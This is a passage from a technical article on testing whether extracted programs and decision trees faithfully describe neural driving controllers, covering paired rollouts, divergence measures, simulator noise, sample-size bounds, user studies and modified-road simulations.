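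In eight combinations, the programs finished and the networks did not. Five of these involved networks trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, and most of those networks couldn't finish even their own training track, so we would expect them to crash elsewhere. In the other three, most of the networks had learned the training track but still crashed on the new one. For example, PROPEL's programs trained on G-Track lapped E-Road in a median of 124 seconds, while most of the networks crashed there.

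PROPEL's trees were faster than its programs on all five training tracks. On G-Track, for example, the median lap was 78.3 seconds for the trees and 93.7 seconds for the programs. But the trees finished half as many of the unseen combinations as the programs did, which suggests that a controller's speed, as well as its form, affects whether it works on a new track.

### Networks trained to slow down

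Rajabpour and colleagues tested that idea on the networks themselves. They suspected that the 2018 programs had coped with new tracks because they drove slowly, whereas the networks had learned speeds that suited only the training track. They trained new DDPG networks with the same 29 sensors and a reward that can make speed less attractive:

reward = β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5.

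Every term contains V, so the reward is V multiplied by (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|). Driving faster raises the reward when the bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. For a car that is 10 degrees out of line and 0.4 from the centre on the simulator's scale, the bracket is about 0.41 with β = 1, so driving faster still raises the reward. With β = 0.5 it is about −0.08, and the car gets a higher reward by slowing down until it has straightened up.

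The table gives the results next to the 2018 program's times. Lap times for the cautious networks are averages over the networks that finished.

| Driven on | Program (2018) | Cautious networks | Networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01.6 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40.6 | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51.6 | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38.9 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
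| Alpine-2 | 3:16.7 | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19.8 | 2:46 | all 4 |

So networks can cope with these tracks, and the 2018 crashes were not an inevitable result of using one. The later version of the study, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, distinguishes two conditions for success on unfamiliar tasks. The chosen kind of controller must be able to represent a solution that works on them, and training must be able to find it. On this account, programs and networks could both represent a way of driving that transfers to new tracks, but the original training didn't lead the networks to it.

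Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would have lost their advantage if they had found programs that earned more reward on the training tracks. If so, the program's success on E-Road comes partly from the search's failure to copy the network. The search never matched the network's speed on Aalborg, where the program averaged about 59 km/h and the network about 85 km/h. On Ruudskogen the program again averaged about 59 km/h. The explanation "steady engine speed, steer against drift" omits the network's speed, which may well be why the network runs off unfamiliar tracks.

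Speed may not explain the whole difference. On G-Track-1, the program was only 13% slower than the original network and considerably faster than the cautious networks. It was also faster than the cautious networks on G-Track-2 and E-Road, yet all three programs finished on both tracks, while some of the cautious networks crashed. Smoother steering is an obvious possible explanation for the rest, but the re-analysis includes no steering figures.

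The number of inputs also does not explain the crashes by itself. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that networks pick up accidental patterns in inputs that a short program leaves out, but their evidence comes from Karel, a family of grid puzzles. In those puzzles, a small network that received only the nearby squares and its own last action kept a perfect score on four of five tasks when the grid grew to 100 × 100. In TORCS, the cautious networks had all 29 sensors, and most of those that learned the training track still coped with the new tracks.

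Their third task, getting out of a parking space, was hard for both kinds of controller. The gap between the two parked cars was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The networks' success rate fell from 86% to 18%. Programs written as small state machines, which did not imitate these networks, fell from 26% to 16%. The networks and programs had similar success rates on the changed task but very different ones on the original, so similar rates under new conditions don't mean that two controllers behave alike.

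### What the re-analysis leaves open

Most of the cautious networks never learned to complete a lap of their training track, 17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg. The shares of 76%, 69% and 100% count only the networks that did. Of all the cautious networks that Rajabpour and colleagues trained, a third finished G-Track-2, 30% finished E-Road, and 27% finished each of the Aalborg test tracks. Leaving out the failures is reasonable for testing whether a network that has learned one track can drive another, but less so for comparing training methods, because a network that can't finish its own training track is useless.

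The comparison with the original reward is also indirect. Rajabpour and colleagues took the β = 1 figures from the 2018 paper and didn't rerun those networks, so other differences in training could account for part of the improvement. They published a clip of a car crashing on E-Road under the original reward, but one clip doesn't give a success rate. Four successes out of four on the Aalborg tests are compatible with a true success rate of about 50%.

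The largest gap in testing the explanation is that Rajabpour and colleagues fitted no program to the cautious networks. The 2018 program predicts a finished lap on E-Road. That is correct for 9 of the 13 cautious networks, which it never imitated, but for none of the three original networks, which it did imitate. A program fitted to a cautious network would probably finish most of the same laps as that network. But the program might be slow because its grammar contains only simple controllers, while the network might be slow because its reward penalised speed when the car was out of line. They would then have the same result on E-Road but might have different results on a track with sharper bends.

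## Driving the network and the surrogate side by side

The TORCS race results show that the networks crashed on tracks where the extracted programs finished, but not when the two started to drive differently or which decision led to the crash. Verma and colleagues were comparing two drivers, so they didn't need to write down what the program implied about the network before running it. An engineer testing whether the program describes the network does need to write that down, and also needs paired rollouts that record each controller's choices even while the other is driving.

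### The procedure

Suppose the engineer has a simulator with a wet version of the road and wants to know whether the half-page tree still describes the network there. The test goes like this:

1. Fix the modification and its range. For example, let friction vary from 0.5 to 0.9 and the approach speed from 50 to 90 km/h, decide how often each value comes up, and keep everything else as it was in the dry.
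2. Stop changing the tree, and write down what it implies about the network.
3. Draw a set of starts and, for each start, the random events of the drive, such as gusts and the moments when other cars brake.
4. Let the network drive from each start. Record its actions, the car's path and how the drive ends. At every step, also compute the tree's action and record it without applying it.
5. Put the car back at the same start with the same events and let the tree drive. Record the same things, and compute the network's action at every step without applying it.
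6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the dry road, to find out which differences existed before the road changed.

The written prediction must be specific enough for a drive to contradict it. "The network drives carefully in the wet" fits almost any drive, but "the network brakes at least a second before every bend tighter than 100 metres" can turn out false. Without a written prediction, an engineer who has just watched the network slide off a bend can usually find a branch of the tree that seems to explain it. The tree's own drive in step 5 gives a more exact prediction, with a path and an outcome for every start. The written prediction can fail even when the tree describes the network accurately, because the engineer may have misread the tree.

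In step 3, giving both drives the same random seed may not be enough. Once the cars separate, one may meet a lorry that the other never reaches. The simulator then uses its random numbers in a different order in each drive, so the two cars get different gusts from that point on. Drawing the events in advance and storing them in a list avoids this.

The controller that isn't driving also needs the right inputs. When the tree drives, a network that works from camera images needs an image from every position along the way, and when the network drives, the tree needs its distances and angles. If the network uses a short sequence of images, the sequence must come from the drive in progress.

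### What the four records show

Each pair of drives yields four records.

| Record | What it tells the engineer |
|---|---|
| The network's drive | What the network really does on the wet road, and so whether the written prediction was true |
| The tree's drive | Where someone who trusted the tree would expect the car to go |
| The tree's silent actions on the network's drive | At which moments the tree is wrong about the network, in the situations the network gets into |
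| The network's silent actions on the tree's drive | Whether the network would act like the tree if it were in the tree's place |

The earlier example of a gust on a wet road shows why both silent records are useful. A one-line program matched the network perfectly in the dry recordings, but the network's steering had a limit that the program lacked. On the network's drive, the program's silent steering differs from the network's by 0.75 after the gust and by 0.99 seven steps later. On the program's drive, the difference also starts at 0.75 but shrinks to 0.10 after the same seven steps, because the program brings the car back to where the two agree. An engineer who let only the program drive would see a brief disagreement that seemed to resolve.

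Comparing the records also helps find the cause of a difference. If the cars end up far apart although both silent records show tiny differences in action, either small errors grow on this road or the simulator is noisy. A large silent disagreement just before the cars separate suggests that the tree is wrong about that situation. If the paths match but the silent actions don't, the differences are cancelling out.

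### When the cars part

The *time to divergence* is the first moment at which the two cars are more than a chosen distance d apart:

T_d = the smallest t for which |xₜ − x̂ₜ| > d,

where xₜ is the position of the network's car and x̂ₜ that of the surrogate's. If the cars never get that far apart, the engineer records that T_d is longer than the drive, and should not drop the pair, because dropping it would make divergence look faster than it is. *Outcome disagreement* is the share of pairs that end differently, for example with one car on the road and the other off it. It is one minus the outcome agreement defined earlier.

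The two measures can give opposite results. In the gust example with d = 1, the cars diverge after two steps on the dry road and after four on the wet one. Judged by time to divergence alone, the program describes the network better on the wet road, but there only the program's car gets back to the centre, while on the dry road both cars do.

A surrogate can crash as often as the planner it imitates but in different scenes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes two driving planners, each with a surrogate that imitates it and helps to find hard scenes. On 5,119 recorded scenes, the planner SparseDrive chose a path that would collide within three seconds in 1.60% of cases, and its surrogate did so in 1.52%. That is about 82 scenes for the planner and 78 for the surrogate, but only about 47 were the same, or 57% of the planner's collisions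 and 60% of the surrogate's.

Outcome disagreement here is only about 1.3%, because nearly all scenes end without a collision for both. The 57% is more useful for knowing where the planner will crash. The surrogate is still far better than guessing, since the planner is 38 times as likely to collide in a scene the surrogate marks as a collision as in an average scene. These figures compare planned paths with recorded traffic, so they don't include how either controller's driving would affect later scenes.

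### Running the network twice

Paired rollouts depend on the same controller, start and events always producing the same drive. Fujimoto and colleagues make this assumption when they compare runs with and without a disturbance, and say that their protocol does not account for nondeterministic environments. They also warn that identical seeds may not reproduce a result on a GPU, partly because some fast algorithms give slightly different answers each time.

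Driving simulators have the same problem. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA, a popular open-source simulator, can behave differently on repeated runs of the same configuration, and that its pedestrians move at random even with a fixed seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible sources of variation for a mobile robot, including the physics engine, arithmetic rounding, the order in which the computer schedules events, and communication delays.

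The noise can be large enough to change a test's outcome. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of the simulated tests were *flaky*, meaning that their outcome was not repeatable. The researchers discarded those tests, but that would be a mistake when testing an explanation, because if tiny differences can change a drive's outcome, a small error in the tree can too.

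Before comparing the network with the tree, the engineer should run the network twice from every start and measure how much the two runs differ. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between identical CARLA runs, and for paths it recommends looking at the largest deviation over all moments and all road users. If the divergence threshold d is below that deviation, the test would count simulator noise as a failure of the tree.

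Running only the network twice can hide a difference in outcomes. Suppose that from a given start, with noise that varies independently between runs, the network leaves the road with probability p and the tree with probability q. Two runs of the network end differently with probability 2p(1 − p), and a run of the network and a run of the tree end differently with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, both probabilities are 0.5. The tree then appears to match the network as well as the network matches itself, although the network leaves the road five times as often.

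Also running the tree twice solves this. Its two runs disagree 18% of the time, so the average self-disagreement of the two controllers is 34%. Subtracting that from the 50% disagreement between the network and the tree leaves 16%, which is (0.5 − 0.1)². The subtraction gives (p − q)² for any crash probabilities p and q, so the result is zero only when the two controllers crash equally often from that start.

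### How many drives

Suppose the noise is negligible and the network and the tree end every paired drive the same way. If their outcomes disagree at a true rate r, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent drives is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. The engineer can therefore rule out rates above about 10% after 30 drives without a disagreement, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. One disagreement in 300 drives raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

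The n in this rule counts independent drives, so a thousand moments from one drive count once. Two drives that start a metre apart at the same bend give little more information than one. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions that the engineer fixed in the first step. If gusts occur in one drive in twenty, then 300 drives without a disagreement include about 15 with a gust, and those 15 are compatible with a disagreement rate in gusts of up to 18%.

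Measurements that take little compute can reduce the number of drives when the engineer wants an average, such as the mean distance between the cars after three seconds. *X4Val* (2026) estimates a motion planner's average distance from the recorded path three seconds after it takes control. Simulating the drive takes a lot of compute, but the planner's open-loop error on the recording takes little and correlates with the simulated result, so the method uses that error as a *control variate*. If the few simulated scenes have a higher open-loop error than the full set, they are probably harder than usual, and the method lowers its estimate.

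The tree's silent score on existing recordings could reduce the number of simulated drives needed. If that score is available for a very large set of scenes and has correlation ρ with the score from simulated drives, combining the two multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.8, the engineer needs roughly 36% as many simulated drives for the same precision. This helps with averages, but not much with very rare disagreements, because a few hundred drives may contain none of them.

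### Searching for disagreement

If the network and the tree end differently in one drive in a thousand, 300 random drives have only a 26% chance of including such a case. The engineer can instead search for the starts that make the two controllers differ most. The engineer picks a score, such as the largest gap between the cars during the drive, and runs a few random starts and conditions. A search program then keeps the settings with the highest scores, changes them slightly, runs the new ones and repeats.

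The gap is a better score than the outcome because it rises before the outcome changes. In the gust example on the wet road, a push to an offset of 1 produces no gap. After a push to 1.5, both cars return to the centre but are up to 0.32 apart on the way, so a search that follows the gap moves on to larger pushes. Just above 2, it reaches the pushes from which the network's car never returns. A search that used only outcomes would score 1 and 1.5 the same, so the scores would not guide it towards larger pushes.

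Each of these trials still takes two drives. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reduces the effort in a similar search, where simulators running the same driving system may disagree. The researchers train a classifier on earlier runs to predict whether two simulators will disagree about a test, and skip the test if the predicted probability is above 0.7. This saved effort in two of their three case studies. They wanted to avoid disagreements, but the engineer wants to find them, so the engineer would train the classifier on earlier paired drives of the network and the tree, and run the tests with the highest predicted probability of disagreement.

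A search can't estimate how common disagreement is, because it looks for drives where the two controllers disagree. If 40 of 100 searched drives end differently, the rate on wet roads could still be far from 40%. A search that finds no disagreement doesn't give a bound like 3/n either, because a better search might have found one. The engineer therefore needs a random sample to estimate the rate and a separate search to find the worst cases. The search must stay within the range fixed in advance, or it will drift towards impossible conditions, such as a gust that no weather could produce.

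### Getting the car into unusual positions

Some of the most informative starts are positions that the network seldom reaches by itself. The simulator could place the car anywhere, but many positions are impossible in a real drive, such as a car travelling sideways at full speed with no skid before it. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, offer a way to get unusual positions that are still possible:

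1. Let the network act in its training environment, and pause at a random moment.
2. Hand control to an *exploratory policy*, a second controller whose job is to reach states that are rare in training, for a fixed number of steps.
3. Hand control back to the network and let it finish.
4. Show people videos of what the network did from there.

Every state reached this way is possible, at least in the training environment, because a sequence of valid actions led to it. Frost and colleagues explain which environment changes the videos can help people with. The table replaces their grid-world cases with driving cases.

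| Change | Driving example | Do the videos help? |
|---|---|---|
| A new start that the training environment allowed | The car begins near the outer edge of the lane | Yes, in principle, and this is the only case they tested |
| A new start that training could never lead to | The car begins on a road cut off from the training route | Unlikely |
| A change that hardly alters the network's internal picture of the scene | Someone removes a wall far from the road | Probably |
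| New dynamics everywhere | The whole route is wet | Probably not |
| New dynamics in a few places | One bend has a patch of ice | They don't predict the slide, but may show what the network does after it |

The fourth row covers the engineer's wet road. Videos from the dry road would be of little use there, because the same actions from the same start lead somewhere else on a wet road. If the simulator includes a wet road, the engineer can let the exploratory policy drive on it, then start the network and the tree from the same state and compare them.

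Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search over start positions directly with a method called REACT, which encodes each start as a string of bits and keeps a population of ten. In each of 40 rounds, it flips bits, recombines strings, runs the network from the new starts and keeps the ten highest-scoring ones. A start scores high if its path is far from those already in the set, or if it differs from them in how much ground it covers or how certain the network is of its actions.

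REACT was most useful for networks that had not finished learning. The researchers trained a network to move a robot arm to a target and compared it at different stages of training, using a score they call fidelity. After 50,000 training steps, the score was about 0.1 for random starts and 0.8 for the starts REACT chose. After 150,000 steps, the network had learned the task and both scores were about 0.17. Fidelity here measures how much the rewards vary across the chosen runs, so a network that succeeds from every start scores low no matter how well it has been explained. The score is calculated without a surrogate, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation agrees with the network.

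To use the method on a tree, the engineer would replace REACT's score with the distance between the cars driven by the network and the tree. The search could then also find differences when the network is mature, because two controllers that both reach the goal may take different routes.

Forcing a few bad actions on the network is another way to reach unusual states. *xSRL*, which introduced the graph-based explanation mentioned earlier, first identifies states where the network has a high estimated risk of breaking a safety rule, then substitutes actions from a hostile policy in some of them. In a navigation task with obstacles, the graph predicted 63.4% of the network's actions without an attack and 42.8% at an attack rate of 50%. For three agents with added safety training or a safety override, the figure was between 32% and 34%.

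The researchers fitted new graphs to each agent, so the drop shows only that the network's behaviour under attack is harder to summarise. Some of the drop may even come from the attacker's forced actions, if the scores count them along with the network's own. A paired test could avoid both problems by forcing the same bad actions on both cars, then releasing the controls and scoring the original tree only from that moment.

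### Whether people predict the network better

A tree can match the network well and still mislead a person who reads it, so the engineer also needs to know whether the explanation helps people predict what the network will do. The test has the same form as a paired rollout. People study the explanation, write down what they expect the network to do in a new situation, and then see what it does. A second group does the same without the explanation, or with a different one.

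Frost and colleagues ran a study of this kind in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, with a network that had learned to reach a goal in a building of four connected rooms. The network always started in the same room during training, and it usually failed when it started in the room used for the test. Three groups of ten people each watched ten videos. The first group saw random runs from the training room, the second saw runs that included the moments when the network was most certain of its action, and the third saw runs from states the exploratory policy had reached.

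Everyone then watched the beginning of a run in the test room and picked its continuation from three videos, one of which showed the real network. People who had seen the exploratory runs were right 36.4% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Those who had seen the network's most certain moments were right 14.6% of the time, and those who had seen random runs only 4%. The exploratory videos were significantly better than the other two, but mainly because the others misled people. The network nearly always succeeded in the training room, so many people probably chose the wrong answer that showed a controller that always succeeds.

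In the second task, people predicted whether the network would reach the goal from a given state. Accuracy was 69.0% with exploratory videos, 64.1% with the most certain moments and 63.2% with random runs. The groups had 17 to 21 people, and the differences were not significant. The setup also favoured Frost and colleagues' method, because they hand-coded an exploratory policy that could reach every part of a very simple world. They noticed that some participants assumed, as the engineer does about wet bends, that a controller that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

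In the user study for *xSRL*, 270 people answered questions about what an agent would do in a risky state, why it chose an action and whether it would succeed. With the full graph, they answered 60.4% of the questions correctly for agents under attack without a safety mechanism, and 77.4% for agents with one. With a display of only the estimated reward and risk at single moments, the figures were 48.1% and 68.9%. Every group had some explanation, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done without one. Participants also watched videos of an agent succeeding and failing under attack before answering, so some answers may have come from memory.

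Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy in these tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) finds that explanations have varying effects on users, which can even conflict with how well the system performs.

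*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) asked people to work out an algorithm's objective and predict its behaviour. Those whose idea fully matched the true objective were right 97.5% of the time. When the objective was available, compact and aligned, 61% of people had a close or complete match, and otherwise fewer than 1% did. But 8% of participants scored at least 80% with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the real objective. A good score on familiar cases therefore doesn't guarantee that a person, or a tree, has captured how the system works.

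The closest evidence for self-driving cars comes from *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024). Motional, the self-driving car company that carried out the study with researchers at MIT, says it later appeared in *Nature*. The study's system, CW-Net, modifies an existing planner, so it is not a surrogate in the sense used so far. The original planner proposes several paths and scores each one, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the planner's last layer with new layers that assign probabilities to concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist", then score the paths from those probabilities alone. The researchers trained the new layers to pick the same paths as the original planner and left the rest of the network unchanged.

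The concepts therefore cause CW-Net's decisions. Whether they also explain the original planner's decisions depends on how closely the two planners agree. Kenny and colleagues report that the planners' driving scores in simulation differed by less than 1%. This is evidence that they perform equally well, but it doesn't show that they chose the same paths.

They put CW-Net in a real car on a closed course with an experienced safety driver, and describe three situations in which the driver's idea of the car was wrong:

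- The car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The display showed a high probability for "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again.
- The car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped at the same place with almost the same pattern of speed.
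- The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. It turned out that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

The second case is a counterfactual edit on a real road. If the driver had been right, the car would have driven on once the cone was gone, but on the repeat drive it didn't. This result is less direct evidence for the displayed concept, because the team didn't change whatever made the planner detect a stopped vehicle. MIT News quotes Kenny describing this use of the display as feedback that lets people test the system while it is running.

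In the cyclist case, the car's path and outcome were correct because of the backup system, not the network. An engineer who compared only paths would have credited the network with stopping for cyclists. Any rollout test therefore has to record the network's output before a safety system overrides it.

Kenny and colleagues then described the three situations to 120 people online. A control group received a generic explanation, and the other group received CW-Net's. Each person rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation, a large and statistically significant difference. The researchers had chosen situations in which the driver was wrong and the concept display pointed to a better answer, so the study doesn't show how often the display would help on an ordinary drive. It also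 measured whether people gave up a false belief, such as blaming the cone, and not whether they could predict the car's next action, such as where it would brake.

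## Producing the changed road for a test

A paired rollout needs a modified road on which the two controllers can drive. The network's action for one image is easy to compute, but finding out where its car ends up requires letting it drive. For the engineer's wet road, that could mean sending a real car into slippery bends at up to 90 km/h to see whether it stays on the road. Other conditions are too rare to wait for, such as snow at night in a city where it snows once in five years, and a planned bypass doesn't exist yet. The engineer therefore has to use a substitute for the modified road, and each kind leaves something out.

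### Recordings of other drivers

Recordings from real wet roads capture how water and tyres actually behave. If human drivers have covered thousands of kilometres in the rain with a camera running, the engineer can feed each image to the network and the matching measurements to the tree, then compare the two actions. Frequent differences would show that the tree is wrong about the network, but close agreement would be much weaker evidence that the tree is right, because the recordings cover only situations that the human drivers reached. If the drivers slowed for every wet bend, for example, the test would not show what the network does when it enters one too fast.

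*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be between a driving model's training data and the situations it reaches when it drives in simulation. The paper studies SimLingo, a driving VLA that learned from recordings of an expert driving policy, and measures time to collision, the number of seconds until the car would hit another road user if both carried on as they were. Very short times were rare in the expert's recordings but frequent when SimLingo drove. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of SimLingo's failed routes.

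The engineer might try to correct for this by giving more weight to the recorded drives that resemble the network's driving. Let β(a|s) be the probability that the recorded driver takes action a in state s. The probability of a whole drive is a product of controller factors and transition factors. On the same road the transition factors are the same for both drivers and cancel, so the correct weight for a recorded drive is

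w = [π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …] / [β(a₀|s₀) · β(a₁|s₁) · …]

If the network always takes the same action in a given state, w drops to zero at the first step where the recorded driver did something else. If the driver has an independent 90% chance of matching the network at each step, only about one 200-step drive in 1.4 billion will match throughout. Methods that weight single states instead of whole drives discard less data, but no weighting can provide evidence about states missing from the recordings.

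Weighting can't turn dry-road recordings into wet-road ones either. The transition factors no longer cancel, so the weight must also include the ratio p_wet(s′|s, a) / p_dry(s′|s, a) at every step. Computing that ratio requires a model of the wet road, which the engineer lacks. If the car never slid in the dry, there is also no recorded slide to reweight.

A recording can still help predict short drives. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored several driving networks open loop over 4 seconds, the length of the paths the networks plan, and then let them drive the same scenes closed loop for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The open-loop scores somewhat predicted performance on the 4-second drives, but the correlation fell quickly as the drives got longer.

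DiffusionDriveV2, a version of DiffusionDrive refined with rewards computed open loop, scores higher than the original on an open-loop benchmark. But in 8-second closed-loop drives it scored 29.8 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for DiffusionDrive and 91.1 for the recorded human drivers. The correlations rest on a handful of networks, and all these scores measure how well a network drives, not whether a tree describes the network. Still, the open-loop scores stop being informative because the car leaves the recorded states, and that would affect a tree's fidelity score in the same way.

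### Editing a recorded image

Editing a recorded image can produce a situation that nobody recorded. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited images to test whether six published driving networks, three of them driving VLAs, react to pedestrians. They took 246 scenes from Singapore in which a pedestrian was near the car's path. They made one copy of each scene with the pedestrian erased and the background filled in, and another darkened and tinted to resemble night. They then compared the path each network planned for the next 2.5 seconds on the original and on each copy.

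The researchers also checked their edits with a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in all the original images, 89.9% of the darkened ones and 8.5% of those where the pedestrian should have been gone. To find out whether the filled-in patch affected the networks, they pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches changed the networks' plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. Such checks matter even more when comparing a network with a tree, because a leftover smudge can change the network's action but not the action of a tree without camera input.

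Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the planned path by an average of at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre. Where a darkened copy was available, the pedestrian also had to move the path further than the darkening did. The car was standing still in most of the recordings, so an unchanged plan was usually correct. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second, which gave 4,428 combinations of network, scene and speed. In 787 of them, the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went, so the network needed to react. It did so in 15 of these cases (1.9%).

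Of the 121 plans that changed, 43 increased the clearance to the pedestrian and 42 changed in the wrong direction, reducing it. On a second set of images, Yang and colleagues found that removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did, although darkening should not have changed the plans at all.

If a surrogate for one of these networks had a branch that brakes for anyone near the planned path, readers would find the branch believable, but on this evidence it would usually be wrong about the network. One weakness of this evidence is that most of the 787 cases use a substituted speed. A network that also receives earlier frames may have been given both images from a standing car and a speed of 8 metres per second, and that mismatch could itself have disturbed the plan.

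To test whether results from one place predict results in another, the researchers also wrote down seven predictions from 88 frames recorded in Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and checked them on 148 frames from Singapore, where it drives on the left. Four held, including the ranking of the networks by how far they plan to drive. But only 60% of the individual values stayed within the range that the Boston frames implied. An engineer could write down predictions about a tree in the same way, and should expect rankings to transfer better than exact figures.

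One edited frame doesn't show how the car would go on to drive, because the car carries out only the start of each plan before the network receives a new image and plans again. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second with a pedestrian standing 14 metres ahead in its lane. A plan that keeps this speed for 2.5 seconds covers 20 metres and runs through the pedestrian, so the network fails the edited-image test. But if the network plans again every half second, it receives its next two images 10 metres and 6 metres from the pedestrian. Stopping at 6 metres per second squared takes 5.3 metres, so the network can ignore the pedestrian in the first two images, brake at the third and still stop in time. A rate of 1.9% therefore doesn't mean that these networks would hit 98% of the pedestrians. A network may also pass the test and still hit the pedestrian, if it swerves in response to one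 image and steers back at the next.

To follow the whole drive, the engineer would need consistent edited images from every position the car might reach. If the network has several cameras, the edits must also match across them. Yang and colleagues edited only the front camera's images, and for networks with several cameras they kept only scenes in which the pedestrian appeared in no other view.

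Image edits also can't test the effect of a change in grip. Painting puddles onto the asphalt in an image shows how the network reacts to the look of a wet road, but not how the car responds to the steering. If the wet road looks the same as the dry one, an image edit can't represent the difference at all.

### Simulated roads

A simulator produces a new image wherever the car goes, so the network can drive the modified road from start to finish. Mallak and Maalouf used a simulator called VISTA, which redraws recorded real roads from the car's current position. They changed up to three of their five factors at once. Each drive lasted up to 200 steps, just under seven seconds, and succeeded if the car reached the end without being stopped early for a reason such as leaving the road. The table gives the average fall in success compared with each network's own training conditions.

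| What changed | Fall in success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81.0% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Rural to urban, spring to summer, day to night | 72.9% |

If the urban setting and the darkness had affected driving independently, the success rate would have fallen by about 52% when both changes were made. The actual fall was smaller than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may restore some of the edges that darkness hides.

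The 81% figure needs more care because a fall from spring to summer can only come from a network trained in spring. The study describes one such network, trained on five recordings without pretrained image features. Many of the summer-trained networks behind the 31% figures had more recordings, pretrained features or both. Some of the difference between rows therefore comes from which networks the researchers averaged, not only from how the changes interact.

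The study didn't involve surrogates, but its results suggest how one would perform. A tree that takes exact distances and angles from the simulator and completes every drive by day would also complete every drive at night. It would then disagree with the network on the outcome of each drive the network fails, so if the network's success rate fell from 100% to 69%, outcome agreement would also fall to 69%.

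Interactions also make testing laborious, because the engineer can't test the tree at night and in a city separately and then combine the results. VISTA's factors allow 96 combinations in principle (two scenes, four seasons, three kinds of weather, two times of day and two kinds of other road user). Of these, 66 differ from any given training condition in one to three factors. Ruling out an outcome disagreement rate above 1% takes about 300 paired drives without a disagreement, so testing all 66 separately would take nearly 20,000 paired drives.

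The five factors don't include tyre grip. The 6.9% drop in rain measures only the effect of rain in the images, so an engineer can't use it to judge the effect of longer braking distances. Testing grip requires a simulator that models tyre friction, as SceneFactory does.

Many fast simulations leave out tyre friction. For their short predictions, Zhong and colleagues use a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as two wheels that always roll in the direction they point. A car in this model can't slide, so the network and the tree would both get round a wet bend where a real car would slide off the road.

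### Separating the network's faults from the simulator's

A network may drive badly in a simulator because the simulated images, or the way the simulated car responds, differ from those in training. BridgeSim is a platform for separating such causes. It converts scenes from the CARLA simulator and three collections of real recordings (nuPlan, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset) into a common description of the map, the movements of other road users and the traffic lights, then runs them all in a single simulation engine. The camera positions, the car's dynamics and the conversion of planned paths into steering and throttle stay the same, whichever simulator or data set a network was trained on.

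Zhao and colleagues can therefore compare networks trained on different data on the same drives. Two networks trained on CARLA images scored 31.0 and 26.3 on the 8-second drives. Networks trained on real recordings from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, scored between 26.3 and 52.1. The platform can also make the other cars replay a recording, follow simple rules for keeping their distance, or act as adversaries. RAP, one of the networks trained on real recordings, scored 60.0 among rule-following cars and 51.8 among adversarial ones.

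The platform runs every scene in a single engine, so an error in that engine would affect every result. It also keeps the car's dynamics fixed, so none of these comparisons includes a change in grip.

One experiment isolates the effect of the images. The researchers redrew recorded scenes in the simulator's graphics, kept the car's recorded positions, and measured how far the networks' planned paths were from the human driver's. The networks planned much worse on the redrawn images. The researchers recovered much of the loss by adding a network trained to translate between the internal features that the two kinds of image produce. The road had not changed, so an engineer who compared the network with a tree on such images would see disagreement caused by the simulator.

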